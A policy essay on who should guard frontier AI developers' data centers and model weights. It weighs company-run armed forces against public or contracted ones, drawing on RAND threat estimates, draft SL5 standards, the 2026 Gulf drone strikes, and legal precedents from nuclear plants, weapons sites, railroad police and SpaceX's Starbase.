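# Public protective forces versus armed private forces at AI developers

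## Who guards AI developers now, and what are the alternatives?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their offices and data centers hold things that a foreign state might want to steal or a violent group might want to destroy. The companies mostly rely on ordinary private guards, who have little more legal power than any other private person. Governments could add an armed response by giving the companies legal authority to run their own armed forces, or by posting police, soldiers or other public employees at the companies' sites. The choice affects security, how much power a few companies hold, and who answers to voters when a guard shoots somebody. The underlying principle is the state's monopoly on force, its claim that only it may use physical force or authorize others to use it.

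### What there is to guard

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Armed guards can help stop a thief from carrying out such a drive, but not from copying the weights over a network.

Accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models, are harder to steal and easier to damage. A large data center can hold hundreds of thousands of them, and they depend on cooling, fire suppression and access control systems. In *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that an attacker who compromised those systems could shut down all the computers. Developers also have to protect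 staff, including executives whom strangers recognize and researchers who know how the models work, and some of that protection has to follow them home.

Most staff work in company offices, but the accelerators and the copies of the weights that run on them are in data centers that the developer may not own. Google builds its own, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63 percent of the cloud market, according to written testimony to a House subcommittee in April by Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Some customers fill an entire data center, while others share both the building and the responsibility when something goes wrong. The firm whose weights are at risk is therefore often not the firm that hires the guards, so a law allowing "the company"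 to keep an armed force would have to specify which firm it covered.

### Present protection

Much of the guarding is contract work. One Amazon job in Oregon, which pays $24 to $42 an hour, involves managing outside security vendors and training their workers. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out accelerators, offered $143,000 to $191,000 for a manager to evaluate sites and set security standards. Westfield's *Demand for Physical Security Workers at Data Centers Is Growing* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article, describes both listings and cites a count by the job site Indeed showing that postings that mention both "physical security" and "data centers" have nearly quadrupled since early 2020. Salute, a contractor that works for 80 percent of the world's data center operators, sells guards and security technology from the first day of construction. One of its executives told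 Bloomberg Government in April 2026 that inquiries had jumped within weeks.

Fences, cameras and biometric checkpoints support the guards. Some sites have added robots, mainly Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, which can patrol at all hours without a salary or shift changes, as Tangermann noted in *AI Data Center Security Guards Are Not Human*. Robots appeal partly because the sites can be so large. A project planned in Utah would cover 40,000 acres over several sites, more than twice the area of Manhattan.

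Press accounts from 2026 describe security equipment in some detail but rarely mention whether the guards carry guns. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, which its advisory board published in 2026, set out twelve principles on topics including site selection, layered barriers, minimum access rights and backup systems, but do not mention guards or an armed response.

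Local police supply the armed response. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and less than an hour later appeared at the company's headquarters, where he allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the place down. Security staff approached him, and San Francisco police arrested him and recovered incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene, as the Associated Press reported in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). This arrangement worked against one man in a large city, but that is weak evidence about how it would work against an organized team at a rural data center, where the response time (the time from detecting an attack to the arrival of enough armed people to stop it) could be much longer. Goldenberg (2026) argued in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local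 policing challenge* that police chiefs and sheriffs need to be included in discussions about these sites and need industry support to plan and train for emergencies there.

No general federal rule sets minimum security standards for AI data centers. The US government recognizes sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, and assigns each a lead agency that can set minimum security requirements. Data centers are not a sector of their own. As a result, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study by the think tank American Security Project, they have no responsible agency, and there is no general federal requirement to run background checks on people with access to AI data centers. Cloud systems that host federal data must meet federal physical security rules, but owners of other data centers choose their own protections.

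### What an ordinary private guard may do

In the United States, rules for private guards vary by state. According to Georgetown Law's *Fact Sheet* on private security services, all but nine states require security companies to hold a license, and nearly all require guards to train. Many states also have rules for armed guards. California requires them to have a firearms qualification card, Pennsylvania requires a course in handling lethal weapons, and some states ask for a psychological evaluation. A private guard at a data center may therefore lawfully carry a gun after meeting the state's requirements.

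The permit does not expand the guard's right to shoot, which is generally the same as anyone else's. A guard may use deadly force, meaning force likely to kill or cause serious injury, when the guard reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent imminent death or serious injury to the guard or another person. Many states also allow it to stop certain violent felonies, such as robbery. Most do not allow it merely to protect property. Texas is the best-known exception. Its penal code permits deadly force in some circumstances to stop burglary, or theft at night, if the person reasonably believes that nothing less would protect the property.

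Guards mostly rely on citizen's arrest to detain people. In most states, a private person may hold someone who has committed a felony until the police come, and in many states may do the same for a lesser offense committed in the private person's presence. Guards face more legal risk than police officers because the law generally protects an officer who had good grounds for an arrest but turned out to be wrong. Under the traditional rule, a private person who arrests someone for a felony that never happened can be sued for false imprisonment. Guards may also tell trespassers to leave and use reasonable, non-deadly force to remove them.

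Suppose a thief walks unarmed toward the gate with a drive full of model weights. In most states, the guard may block the way and grab the thief but may not shoot. The guard may shoot if the thief draws a gun. A police officer would face a similar limit, because the Supreme Court held in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect who poses no significant threat of death or serious injury. One could argue that stolen weights of a dangerous enough model are such a threat, but that argument would be new. Federal rules allow more force at a few kinds of site, chiefly those that hold nuclear weapons or material. Letting guards or police shoot to protect weights would require a similar rule.

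Off-duty police officers often work private security jobs, sometimes with exemptions from the rules that bind other guards. Their double role as public and private guards raises questions about who is liable for what they do. A company cannot create a force with real powers simply by arming more people. Private paramilitary activity is unlawful in all 50 states, so such a force needs a law authorizing it.

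### Four ways to add an armed response

A protective force is an armed group whose job is to stop attacks on a particular site. An AI developer could get one in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who employs the guards | Who commands them | Who pays | Who grants the legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run armed force | The company | The company | The company | A legislature or agency, which gives the guards extra powers over weapons, arrest or force |
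| Government-contracted force | A private security firm | The firm's supervisors, under government rules and direction | The government, which may bill the company | The government, through the contract and the law behind it |
| Public protective force | The government | The government | Taxpayers, the company or both | The law that gives police or soldiers their powers |
| Split arrangement | The company at the gate, the government for the armed response | Each commands its own people | The company for the gate, either side for the response | Ordinary state law at the gate, public powers for the response |

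American railroad police come close to the company-run model, since railroads employ them and states commission them as officers. Many federal buildings have government-contracted guards. Under both arrangements, the guards can be uniformed private employees who carry guns under a public license. A company that runs its own force can dismiss the commander or send the guards to another site, within legal limits. Under a government contract, an agency makes those decisions, and the company being guarded can only request changes.

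A company can also pay for a public force without commanding it. Britain's armed nuclear police are public officers, but the nuclear companies they protect pay most of the cost. AI developers could fund public officers at data centers in the same way. This would answer the complaint that taxpayers should not pay to protect some of the richest firms in the world, though it might raise a new one about officers who depend on a company's money.

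AI developers already have something like a split arrangement, with company guards on site and police on call. But those police have no particular duty to the site. They come from wherever they are, with whatever they are carrying, and may never have seen the building. In a full split arrangement, a public force is assigned to the site and has a plan for it and a known response time.

### What officials and companies have asked for

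No AI developer appears to have publicly asked for a company-run armed force, and no legislator appears to have explicitly proposed one for AI developers. The closest proposal is a drone bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in April, and Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee introduced a House version in June.

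A company that jams or shoots down a drone now risks breaking federal laws against destroying aircraft, computer fraud and wiretapping. Cotton's bill would exempt the owners of designated high-risk sites and their security staff or contractors from those laws, so that they could track, take over, disable or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat. The Department of Homeland Security would first have to train and certify them, and they could use only approved equipment. The bill sets aside $250 million in grants for equipment. It also treats the guards' actions as federal actions for liability purposes, which shields guards and owners from civil and criminal claims except for gross negligence or willful misconduct. The authority would expire on September 30, 2031.

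The bill's list of sites that must qualify includes nuclear plants and parts of the power grid but no data centers. In *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*, Cotton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that AI data centers could qualify if the department designated them. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected in the same article to "the privatization of a sovereign enforcement power" and warned that companies could later use the precedent to justify much broader powers. The bill covers only drones and gives nobody a new right to arrest or shoot a person. Within that limit, it has the main features of a company-run armed force, since the company employs and directs the guards and a statute lets them use force that other private people may not. The liability clause would go further by giving company guards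 a protection that normally comes with government service without putting them under government command.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has also asked the government to expand the training that prepares state and local police to stop drones. Under the recent SAFER SKIES Act, these officers may stop drones at critical infrastructure once they have trained at a single FBI center in Huntsville, Alabama. By July 2026, officers from only 46 agencies had done so, according to the Chamber's *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026).

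Most other requests concern coordination. CyberScoop reported in *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* that three of the four witnesses at the April hearing where Montgomery testified favored some form of critical infrastructure sector for data centers. Scott Algeier, who runs an information-sharing group for technology companies, took no position on a new sector and said data centers were already part of the discussions. The American Security Project wants the designation and a federal baseline for physical security, and estimates that closing the gaps in cyber and physical defenses will cost $2 billion or more by 2030. Such a baseline could require an armed response, though sector status alone would not. Some former officials, industry insiders and lawyers told Bloomberg Government that companies might move their sites closer to the security level of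 nuclear plants. In the United States, those plants have armed private guards under federal rules.

The larger AI bills of 2026 are not about who guards AI developers. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes Senator Mark Warner's package, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to new frontier models, including their weights, at least 21 days before release. It would also require large data centers to publish their water and power use. Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body for safety standards, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. An Air Force plan could lead to public guards at AI data centers. PubKGroup's *The Air Force Wants to Put Private AI Data Centers* reports that the Air Force would like to host these centers on its own bases, where the military already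 controls entry.

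## What threat would call for an armed force on site?

Company guards and local police already deal with trespassers and lone attackers. An armed force on site would add protection against a narrower group of people who come in person, are ready to use violence, and could achieve their aim before the police arrived. Hardly anyone has attacked an AI developer this way, so the case for such a force depends largely on expert estimates and on planning methods from other industries.

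### How likely experts think an armed attack is

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, drew up the list with help from 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Most of the methods are forms of hacking, bribery or tampering with suppliers. Seven involve physical access, and two of those involve force.

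In an armed break-in, trained agents enter a building and may drug or attack the guards. This costs far more than sneaking in and is riskier for whoever ordered it, because investigators can more easily trace highly trained people to a sponsor. The one example on the list is a robbery at a Chicago data center, where the attackers incapacitated the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth break-in there in two years.

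In a military takeover, an armed force seizes the whole facility. Only states and the very largest criminal organizations could do this. RAND judged it "not too difficult" for them, since their forces train for harder targets, but extremely damaging to the attacker because it would probably provoke retaliation.

The experts also estimated how often each attack would succeed for five classes of attacker. The table compares the two violent methods with bribing or recruiting an insider.

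| Attacker | Scale of the operation | Armed break-in | Military takeover | Insider's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| Crime syndicate, terrorist group or disgruntled employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% |
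| Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | 20–40% | Up to 20% | 60–80% |
| Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 60–80% | 20–40% | Over 80% |

Each figure is the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic security. Success means getting closer to the weights, though the attacker may still have other defenses to beat. At 20 percent each, five independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success.

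The estimates also account for whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead. That helps explain why a leading state has only a 20 to 40 percent chance of a successful takeover, although its army could overrun almost any office building. It could become more willing as models become more valuable. The experts disagreed more about physical attacks than about hacking, and more about states than about weaker attackers, so the highest figures for violent attacks are also among the least certain. All the estimates date from 2024 and cover theft, so they leave out attackers who want only to destroy.

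RAND also described five levels of security, one for each class of attacker. Every level includes guards, and from the third level up, every path to the machines must pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Only the fifth level, SL5, calls for "multiple armed guards" on duty at all times. The recommendations cover what companies should do, not what governments should do, so they do not settle who should employ the armed guards.

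SL5 was still out of reach in 2024. By August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) had concluded that companies could use proven technologies to build SL5 data centers for running trained models, if they accepted limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry. It is therefore now practical to build a site that meets the conditions for armed guards.

### An alarm with no named responder

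The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, is turning that top level into requirements that companies can build to. Senior security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to its work. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), takes its physical requirements from the rules American intelligence agencies apply to rooms that hold highly classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times.

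Sensors must cover every entry point. The draft allows 5 minutes to respond to an alarm where sensitive material is accessible in the room, and 15 minutes where it is in approved locked containers and the room is empty. A data center running a model seems closer to the 5-minute case, because the weights are in working machines day and night.

The draft does not specify how many people should respond, whether they should carry guns, or whether they should be company guards, contractors or police. It also has no equivalent of the earlier requirement for armed guards. These omissions may reflect the draft's scope, since Thiergart and colleagues concentrated on measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and hardware, and expect to add others. But a new armed force also takes time to recruit, vet and train, and may need legislation.

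The omission matters because one guard who checks a door within 5 minutes could meet the alarm requirement, but stopping an armed team would take more people. Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site manager would also certify the facility. The task force lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

### The attacks of 2026

The most damaging attacks on data centers in 2026 came from the air. On March 1, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported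 that two of the three zones in Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates went offline, and that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf took down or degraded about 60 cloud services, according to The Record (*Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*). The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

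On March 11 a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah and disrupted pay for parts of the Iranian military. The same day, a news outlet affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates that belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and Oracle. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described both events in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* and pointed out that technology companies "do not have their own armies or air defenses."

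Harding wanted the US government to treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, share more intelligence with the companies, and consider insuring them against acts of war. All three proposals are for government action, and none involves guards.

Attacks inside the United States were much smaller. A man allegedly firebombed Sam Altman's home in April and then went to OpenAI's headquarters. Someone also shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data center project that spring. No organized armed group appears to have attacked an American AI data center in 2026.

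Two of the three places in these incidents were private homes, which a force stationed at a data center would not have protected. SL5 does include protection for executives and for people who handle sensitive material. The Indianapolis official was a city politician, however, and a company has no obvious reason to do the police's job of protecting city politicians.

### The response has to arrive in time

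Planners who protect nuclear plants and other high-value sites work from a simple rule: a response helps only if it arrives before the intruders finish. The clock starts at the first alarm, because a fence that slows intruders before anyone has noticed them gives the responders no extra time. The responders are in time if

**time the intruders still need after the alarm > response time**

They must then win the fight, so the chance of stopping an attack is the chance of arriving in time multiplied by the chance of winning after arrival. A force that arrives in time for 90 percent of attacks and wins 80 percent of those fights stops 72 percent of attacks.

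An attack's end point depends on what the intruders want. Saboteurs are done once they have caused the damage, but thieves still have to get out, which gives responders a few more minutes.

Suppose a small armed team sets off an alarm at the fence of a rural data center, then takes 2 minutes to cross the grounds, 3 to get into the building, 3 to reach the right hall, and 4 to damage or remove equipment. Sabotage would be complete 12 minutes after the alarm. Thieves would need another 3 minutes to leave, for a total of 15.

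Assume also that responders on site need 1 minute to assess the alarm and 3 minutes to reach the intruders. For responders off site, assessing the alarm and sending people out takes 2 minutes. A nearby station is 8 minutes away by road, and the nearest patrol car is 20 minutes away. Gathering enough police to confront an armed team takes 45 minutes in all.

| Responders | Response time | Against sabotage (12 minutes) | Against theft (15 minutes) |
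|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on site | 4 minutes | 8 minutes to spare | 11 minutes to spare |
| Ten at a nearby station | 10 minutes | 2 minutes to spare | 5 minutes to spare |
| First patrol car | 22 minutes | 10 minutes late | 7 minutes late |
| Enough police to face the team | 45 minutes | 33 minutes late | 30 minutes late |

These numbers are invented, and they would be quite different for a site in a city with a large police department, but the example shows why distance matters so much. Responders would arrive in time if they took 5 minutes, as in the draft standard's stricter case. If they took 15 minutes, they would be too late to prevent sabotage and would reach the fence just as the thieves were leaving.

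Early detection matters as much as a fast response. If the first alarm sounds only when intruders enter the hall, saboteurs need just 4 more minutes, and even responders on site arrive just as the sabotage is complete. Stronger doors and walls can make up for a slow response if the alarm sounds before intruders reach them. In this example, the distant police would arrive in time to stop sabotage if barriers added more than 33 minutes. That much delay would be hard to achieve, but a few extra minutes would make the nearby station a much safer choice, and its responders could cover several sites.

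Federal rules require at least ten armed responders at an American nuclear power plant. Keeping ten on duty around the clock takes about 51 people, before counting supervisors. Ten posts staffed all year come to 87,600 hours. A responder working full time is paid for 2,080 hours a year (40 a week), but is available for only 1,720 after 200 hours of leave and sickness and 160 of training.

Fifty-one responders would cost about $7.7 million a year, assuming $150,000 per person for pay, benefits and equipment. A site with 200,000 accelerators at $30,000 each holds $6 billion worth of chips, so the responders' annual cost would be about 0.13 percent of the chips' price. Cost alone would not deter a large developer, but thirty such sites would need about 1,500 armed people.

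### Theft without a break-in

An attacker who wants the weights has easier options than an armed assault. In the estimates above, a crime syndicate has a 60 to 80 percent chance of success with bribery and at most a 20 percent chance with an armed break-in. Even a leading state does better with an insider, who may copy files for months without setting off an alarm, and hackers can work remotely.

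Armed responders are even less useful for protecting the techniques that developers use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the 2024 work to these techniques, which pass between people in documents, conversations and conference talks. The study's participants rated human intelligence threats, such as recruiting employees, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Unarmed guards can help a little by searching bags and enforcing rules on visitors and devices.

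Physical theft could become more attractive as digital defenses improve. One version of the SL5 benchmark allows no more than 50 gigabytes to leave the isolated network each month, not counting weights inside tamper-resistant hardware. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take 40 months to leak, so a thief in a hurry would have more reason to steal the hardware. RAND warned that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another. An armed response against thieves therefore makes most sense at sites that have already closed the easier routes. A developer whose employees can still copy the weights to a laptop could better spend $7.7 million a year elsewhere.

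### Locking or erasing the weights

Stolen plutonium stays dangerous whoever holds it, so nuclear guards must keep it on site or get it back. An AI company can encrypt its model weights, which makes a stolen drive useless without the key. If intruders break in, the system can destroy the key or erase the weights within seconds, faster than any armed team could respond. As long as the company has another copy elsewhere, it loses some hours or days of service but keeps the model.

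The 2024 and 2026 documents both contain parts of this idea. The SL5 benchmark rules out any backup method for recovering a lost key. The draft standard requires chips in the most protected areas to detect tampering, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest the response may include erasing sensitive data.

The argument for special powers to shoot thieves is weaker if the company can destroy the key to an encrypted drive. Once the key is destroyed, a thief who takes the drive poses no danger through the weights, so shooting the thief would protect only the value of the drive.

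Erasing the weights also has weaknesses. Chips must decrypt the weights to use them, and makers of commercial AI chips do not design their current protections to withstand physical attack, according to Thiergart and colleagues. An attacker with enough time and skill might recover data from running machines. If erasure is automatic, a false alarm can interrupt service for many customers, and a company that loses money each time may make the trigger less sensitive. Armed intruders could also threaten employees until they unlock the system, though requiring approval from a second person at another site would make that harder.

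Guards could still help by delaying intruders until the erasure finishes, which might take a minute or two. Delaying intruders that long is far easier than defeating them, and strong doors might also do so.

None of this protects the machines. An attacker who wants to shut down a data center might even set off the erasure on purpose.

### Missiles and armies

Guards with rifles cannot stop the kind of attack that hit the Gulf data centers. Small drones are a partial exception, and the drone bill now before Congress would let some site owners bring them down. But stopping military drones and missiles requires air defenses that private companies do not have. The kind of deterrence Harding proposed also depends on governments.

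A ground assault by an army would probably overwhelm a site force. RAND suggested that foreign militaries might attack strategically important AI models, and compared this with Russia's attack on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Ukrainian national guardsmen defended the plant in March 2022, but the Russian army captured it within hours. A public force could not hold the plant, and ten or even fifty company guards would hardly have done better.

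Such an assault is hard to imagine in Oregon or Virginia, but easier in some of the countries where American companies now build data centers. The soldiers could also be the host government's own, as when Myanmar's army raided data centers during its 2021 coup.

### Sabotage by a small armed team

The strongest case for armed responders on site is therefore the threat of an armed team small enough for them to defeat and fast enough to finish before the police arrive. Such a team would most likely aim to destroy rather than steal, since there are easier ways to steal and erasure can prevent theft. A foreign state might prefer such a team to a missile because it could deny responsibility, though RAND noted that trained agents are easier to trace than ordinary burglars. Domestic extremists might also attempt an attack, with fewer resources.

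A state would have a motive to attack a data center if that one site gave a rival a large lead. Thiergart and colleagues saw SL5 mainly as protection for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and they argued that hostile states would have strong incentives to steal such a capability or to stop a rival from having it. At most a few sites fit that description. An ordinary data center that serves chatbots and office software would be a much less attractive target, and its operator could move some of the work elsewhere after an attack.

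The harm would also differ from that of an attack on a nuclear plant, because wrecked accelerators are expensive and slow to replace but do not release radiation. In the Gulf, by Harding's account, the damage was moderate but the disruption was extensive because banks and other businesses depended on the sites. The public has a direct interest in defending an AI data center that hospitals, payment systems or the military rely on. If the main loss falls on the company's shareholders, the usual answer is insurance and spare capacity.

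An armed team of intruders would also endanger the people inside, and the law already allows licensed guards to shoot to protect them. To stop such a team, a company would mostly need more guards, better training and suitable weapons. Extra legal power to shoot would matter mainly when intruders threatened only machines or model weights.

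## How would a company get an armed force with legal authority?

Licensed guards may already shoot to save lives, so a company that wanted its guards to have more power than that would need a new law. The law could allow heavier weapons, give guards a police officer's power to arrest, or let them use deadly force to protect property. These powers are separate, and American law has given each to private employees in some industry. No American law grants them specifically to AI developers, though a few states already let almost any business apply for its own police.

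### Nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, requires the owner of an American nuclear power plant to defend it with armed guards, hired directly or through a security firm, as a condition of the license. eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* requires at least ten armed responders inside the fenced area around the reactor at all times, with no other duties that could interfere with their response.

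Ten is the minimum, and the actual number depends on the "design basis threat", the NRC's partly secret description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The owner works out how many responders the plant would need to defeat them and writes the number into a security plan, which the NRC must approve. Where practicable, the owner also keeps agreements with local police that record how long officers would take to arrive.

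Less dangerous sites need less protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Armed Response* explains that either the company's own force or the local police may respond to an attack, depending on the importance of the material. A similar scale for AI could reserve armed responders for the few sites whose loss would matter most.

The rule gives plant guards no special right to shoot. Owners must train guards to use deadly force when the guards reasonably believe it is necessary to defend themselves or others, or when state or federal law otherwise allows it. Each plant's contingency plan must therefore discuss the state laws that govern its response, and FindLaw's version of the requirement gives deadly force as an example. States can widen the right to use deadly force, and an Arizona statute lets armed guards at commercial nuclear plants use it to prevent a list of crimes that includes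 arson and terrorism. A state could pass a similar law for AI data centers without waiting for Congress.

Section 161A of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 2005, lets the NRC authorize nuclear plant guards to carry machine guns, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and large magazines, even where state law forbids them. Private companies generally cannot buy machine guns made after 1986. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also bans many semiautomatic rifles and the sale of magazines that hold more than ten rounds, with few exceptions for private guards.

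Plant owners have to apply for this authority, and their guards must pass a federal firearms background check. The procedures are in sections 73.15 and 73.17 of the NRC's rules, listed in Lexaris' *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*. Few companies seem to use these procedures. PolicyRisk's *NRC Refreshes Gun Checks for Nuclear Site Security Guards* (2026) cites an NRC estimate that six respondents submit about 360 checks a year, although one company may own several plants.

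The NRC can withdraw the weapons authority. It can also revoke the license a reactor needs to run, so an owner who neglects security risks losing the whole business.

This system is becoming looser. In April 2026 the NRC approved plans to inspect plant security with about half the resources it used before (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*). From 2028 companies will also lead the mock attacks that test their own defenses, which the NRC leads now (Frazin 2026, *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements*).

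In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) also proposed to rewrite the security rules. *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* presents this as a move away from decades-old prescriptive requirements and toward "credible risks". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* that owners could fire their armed responders and rely entirely on local police. The proposal was apparently not final by late October, when gHale's (2026) *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* described a different rule as the first major reactor change to come out of the same executive order.

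If the NRC lets some reactors rely on outside police despite the risk of a radiation release, AI companies will find it harder to argue that a data center needs its own armed responders. The comparison is not conclusive, because a regulator may relax a rule to cut costs even if the danger has not changed.

### Energy Department weapons sites

The United States makes and stores nuclear weapons and their parts at sites such as Pantex in Texas and Y-12 in Tennessee. The government owns these sites, but private contractors employ the guards, who have more legal authority than the guards at a power plant.

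Section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Energy Department authorize contractors' employees to carry firearms and make arrests without a warrant. These guards may arrest someone for a federal offense committed in front of them, or for a federal felony they have reasonable grounds to believe the person committed, but only if the person is in the area of the offense or fleeing directly from it. They may use this power only to enforce the laws that protect government property in the department's care and the criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act.

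The department's rule on deadly force also permits more than ordinary law does. If nothing less would work, guards may shoot to prevent the theft or sabotage of a nuclear weapon, or of enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium to be a serious concern, and to keep the thief from escaping. According to FindLaw's *Use of deadly force*, the department considers these offenses "to pose a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm". Guards must first give a warning if feasible, and may not fire warning shots.

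The wording closely follows the test in *Tennessee v. Garner* for shooting a fleeing suspect. The rule treats the theft of a bomb, or of the material for one, as a danger to life. It does not say that guards may kill to protect valuable property.

An agency could try the same approach for model weights by naming the models whose theft would endanger many people. That finding would be harder to defend than one about plutonium, whose dangers are well understood, because the danger from a stolen model depends on what the thief can do with it and on whether the company has already destroyed the encryption key. A judge deciding whether a particular shooting was reasonable would not have to accept the agency's view.

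Government ownership is also central to this model. Section 161k covers property under U.S. jurisdiction at facilities the government owns or has under contract. In 2025 the Energy Department selected four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, for private AI data centers. It is unclear whether the guards there could use their special powers to protect a tenant's chips. A developer on private land would need a new statute.

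The department can withdraw a guard's authority or replace the contractor, so the contractor cannot decide by itself what its guards are used for.

### Railroad and company police

Many American railroads employ their own police. A state commissions the officers, which gives them police powers, while the railroad pays them and assigns their work. Since 1990 federal law has let an officer commissioned in one state use police powers in any other state where the railroad owns property, to the same extent as that state's own officers. The officer may use those powers there only to protect the railroad's employees, passengers, property or cargo.

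An AI company with data centers in ten states would find such a law convenient. Railroads have a better claim to it because a train can pass through several states in a day, while a data center stays in one place. Chip shipments are the nearest parallel in AI. A truck carrying 1,000 accelerators at $30,000 each holds $30 million of cargo that is attractive to thieves and easy to resell.

Some states offer similar powers to other businesses. In North Carolina the attorney general commissions company police, who have the same arrest powers as city officers on property owned by their employer or its clients. They may also leave the property to chase someone who has just committed an offense there. Their employer must carry liability insurance, and the attorney general can suspend or revoke a commission.

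In Virginia, a company can ask a circuit court to appoint a "special conservator of the peace", with arrest powers in a place the court specifies, for up to four years at a time. The company has to show that the appointment is necessary for security, and the court can restrict the conservator's weapons. South Carolina goes further and gives licensed private guards a sheriff's power of arrest on the property they protect.

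All three states have large data centers, and northern Virginia has more data center capacity than anywhere else in the world. None of the three laws is about AI, but none specifically excludes AI companies. A data center owner in Virginia could therefore seek armed guards with arrest powers without new legislation. Pennsylvania once made it easy for mining and steel companies to get police commissions for their guards, and these Coal and Iron Police became notorious.

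A commission mainly changes how the law of arrest applies to the officer, who gains the protection that police have when they make a reasonable mistake. The officer has roughly the same right to use deadly force as other police.

The U.S. Marshals Service can also deputize people outside the government, such as the private guards who protect federal courthouses, and can end the deputation when it chooses.

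### A town with its own police

A company whose workers live around its site may not need a special commission, because the workers could vote to form a city, which can hire police under ordinary law. In May 2025, the people living around SpaceX's rocket launch site in South Texas voted 212 to 6 to form a city called Starbase. Fortune reported that most of the voters worked for SpaceX. The first mayor was a SpaceX vice president. SpaceX became an AI developer in 2026, when it acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models, though its AI data centers are mostly around Memphis, Tennessee.

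Starbase first tried to pay for a team of county deputies, but the deal fell through. The city then created a police department after several incidents in which strangers turned up hoping to see or speak to SpaceX founder Elon Musk. Police1's *Starbase, home to SpaceX, launches hiring for new police department* reported in September 2026 that the city was recruiting six officers and two sergeants, who would patrol in Tesla Cybertrucks. They still needed approval from the Texas Commission on Law Enforcement, which licenses the state's police. The chief, Glenn Bennett, had been a lieutenant in the Texas city of Belton, according to KXXV's *Belton lieutenant lands Starbase police chief role*.

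Starbase's officers are public employees and their chief answers to an elected City Commission, but their job includes protecting SpaceX's property. The city's advertisement for the post, *Public Safety Director / Future Chief of Police*, lists "nationally significant aerospace infrastructure and high-value assets" among the things to protect. It also describes the population of about 500 as mainly SpaceX employees and their families. The force is formally public, but most of the voters who could replace its commanders depend on SpaceX for their income.

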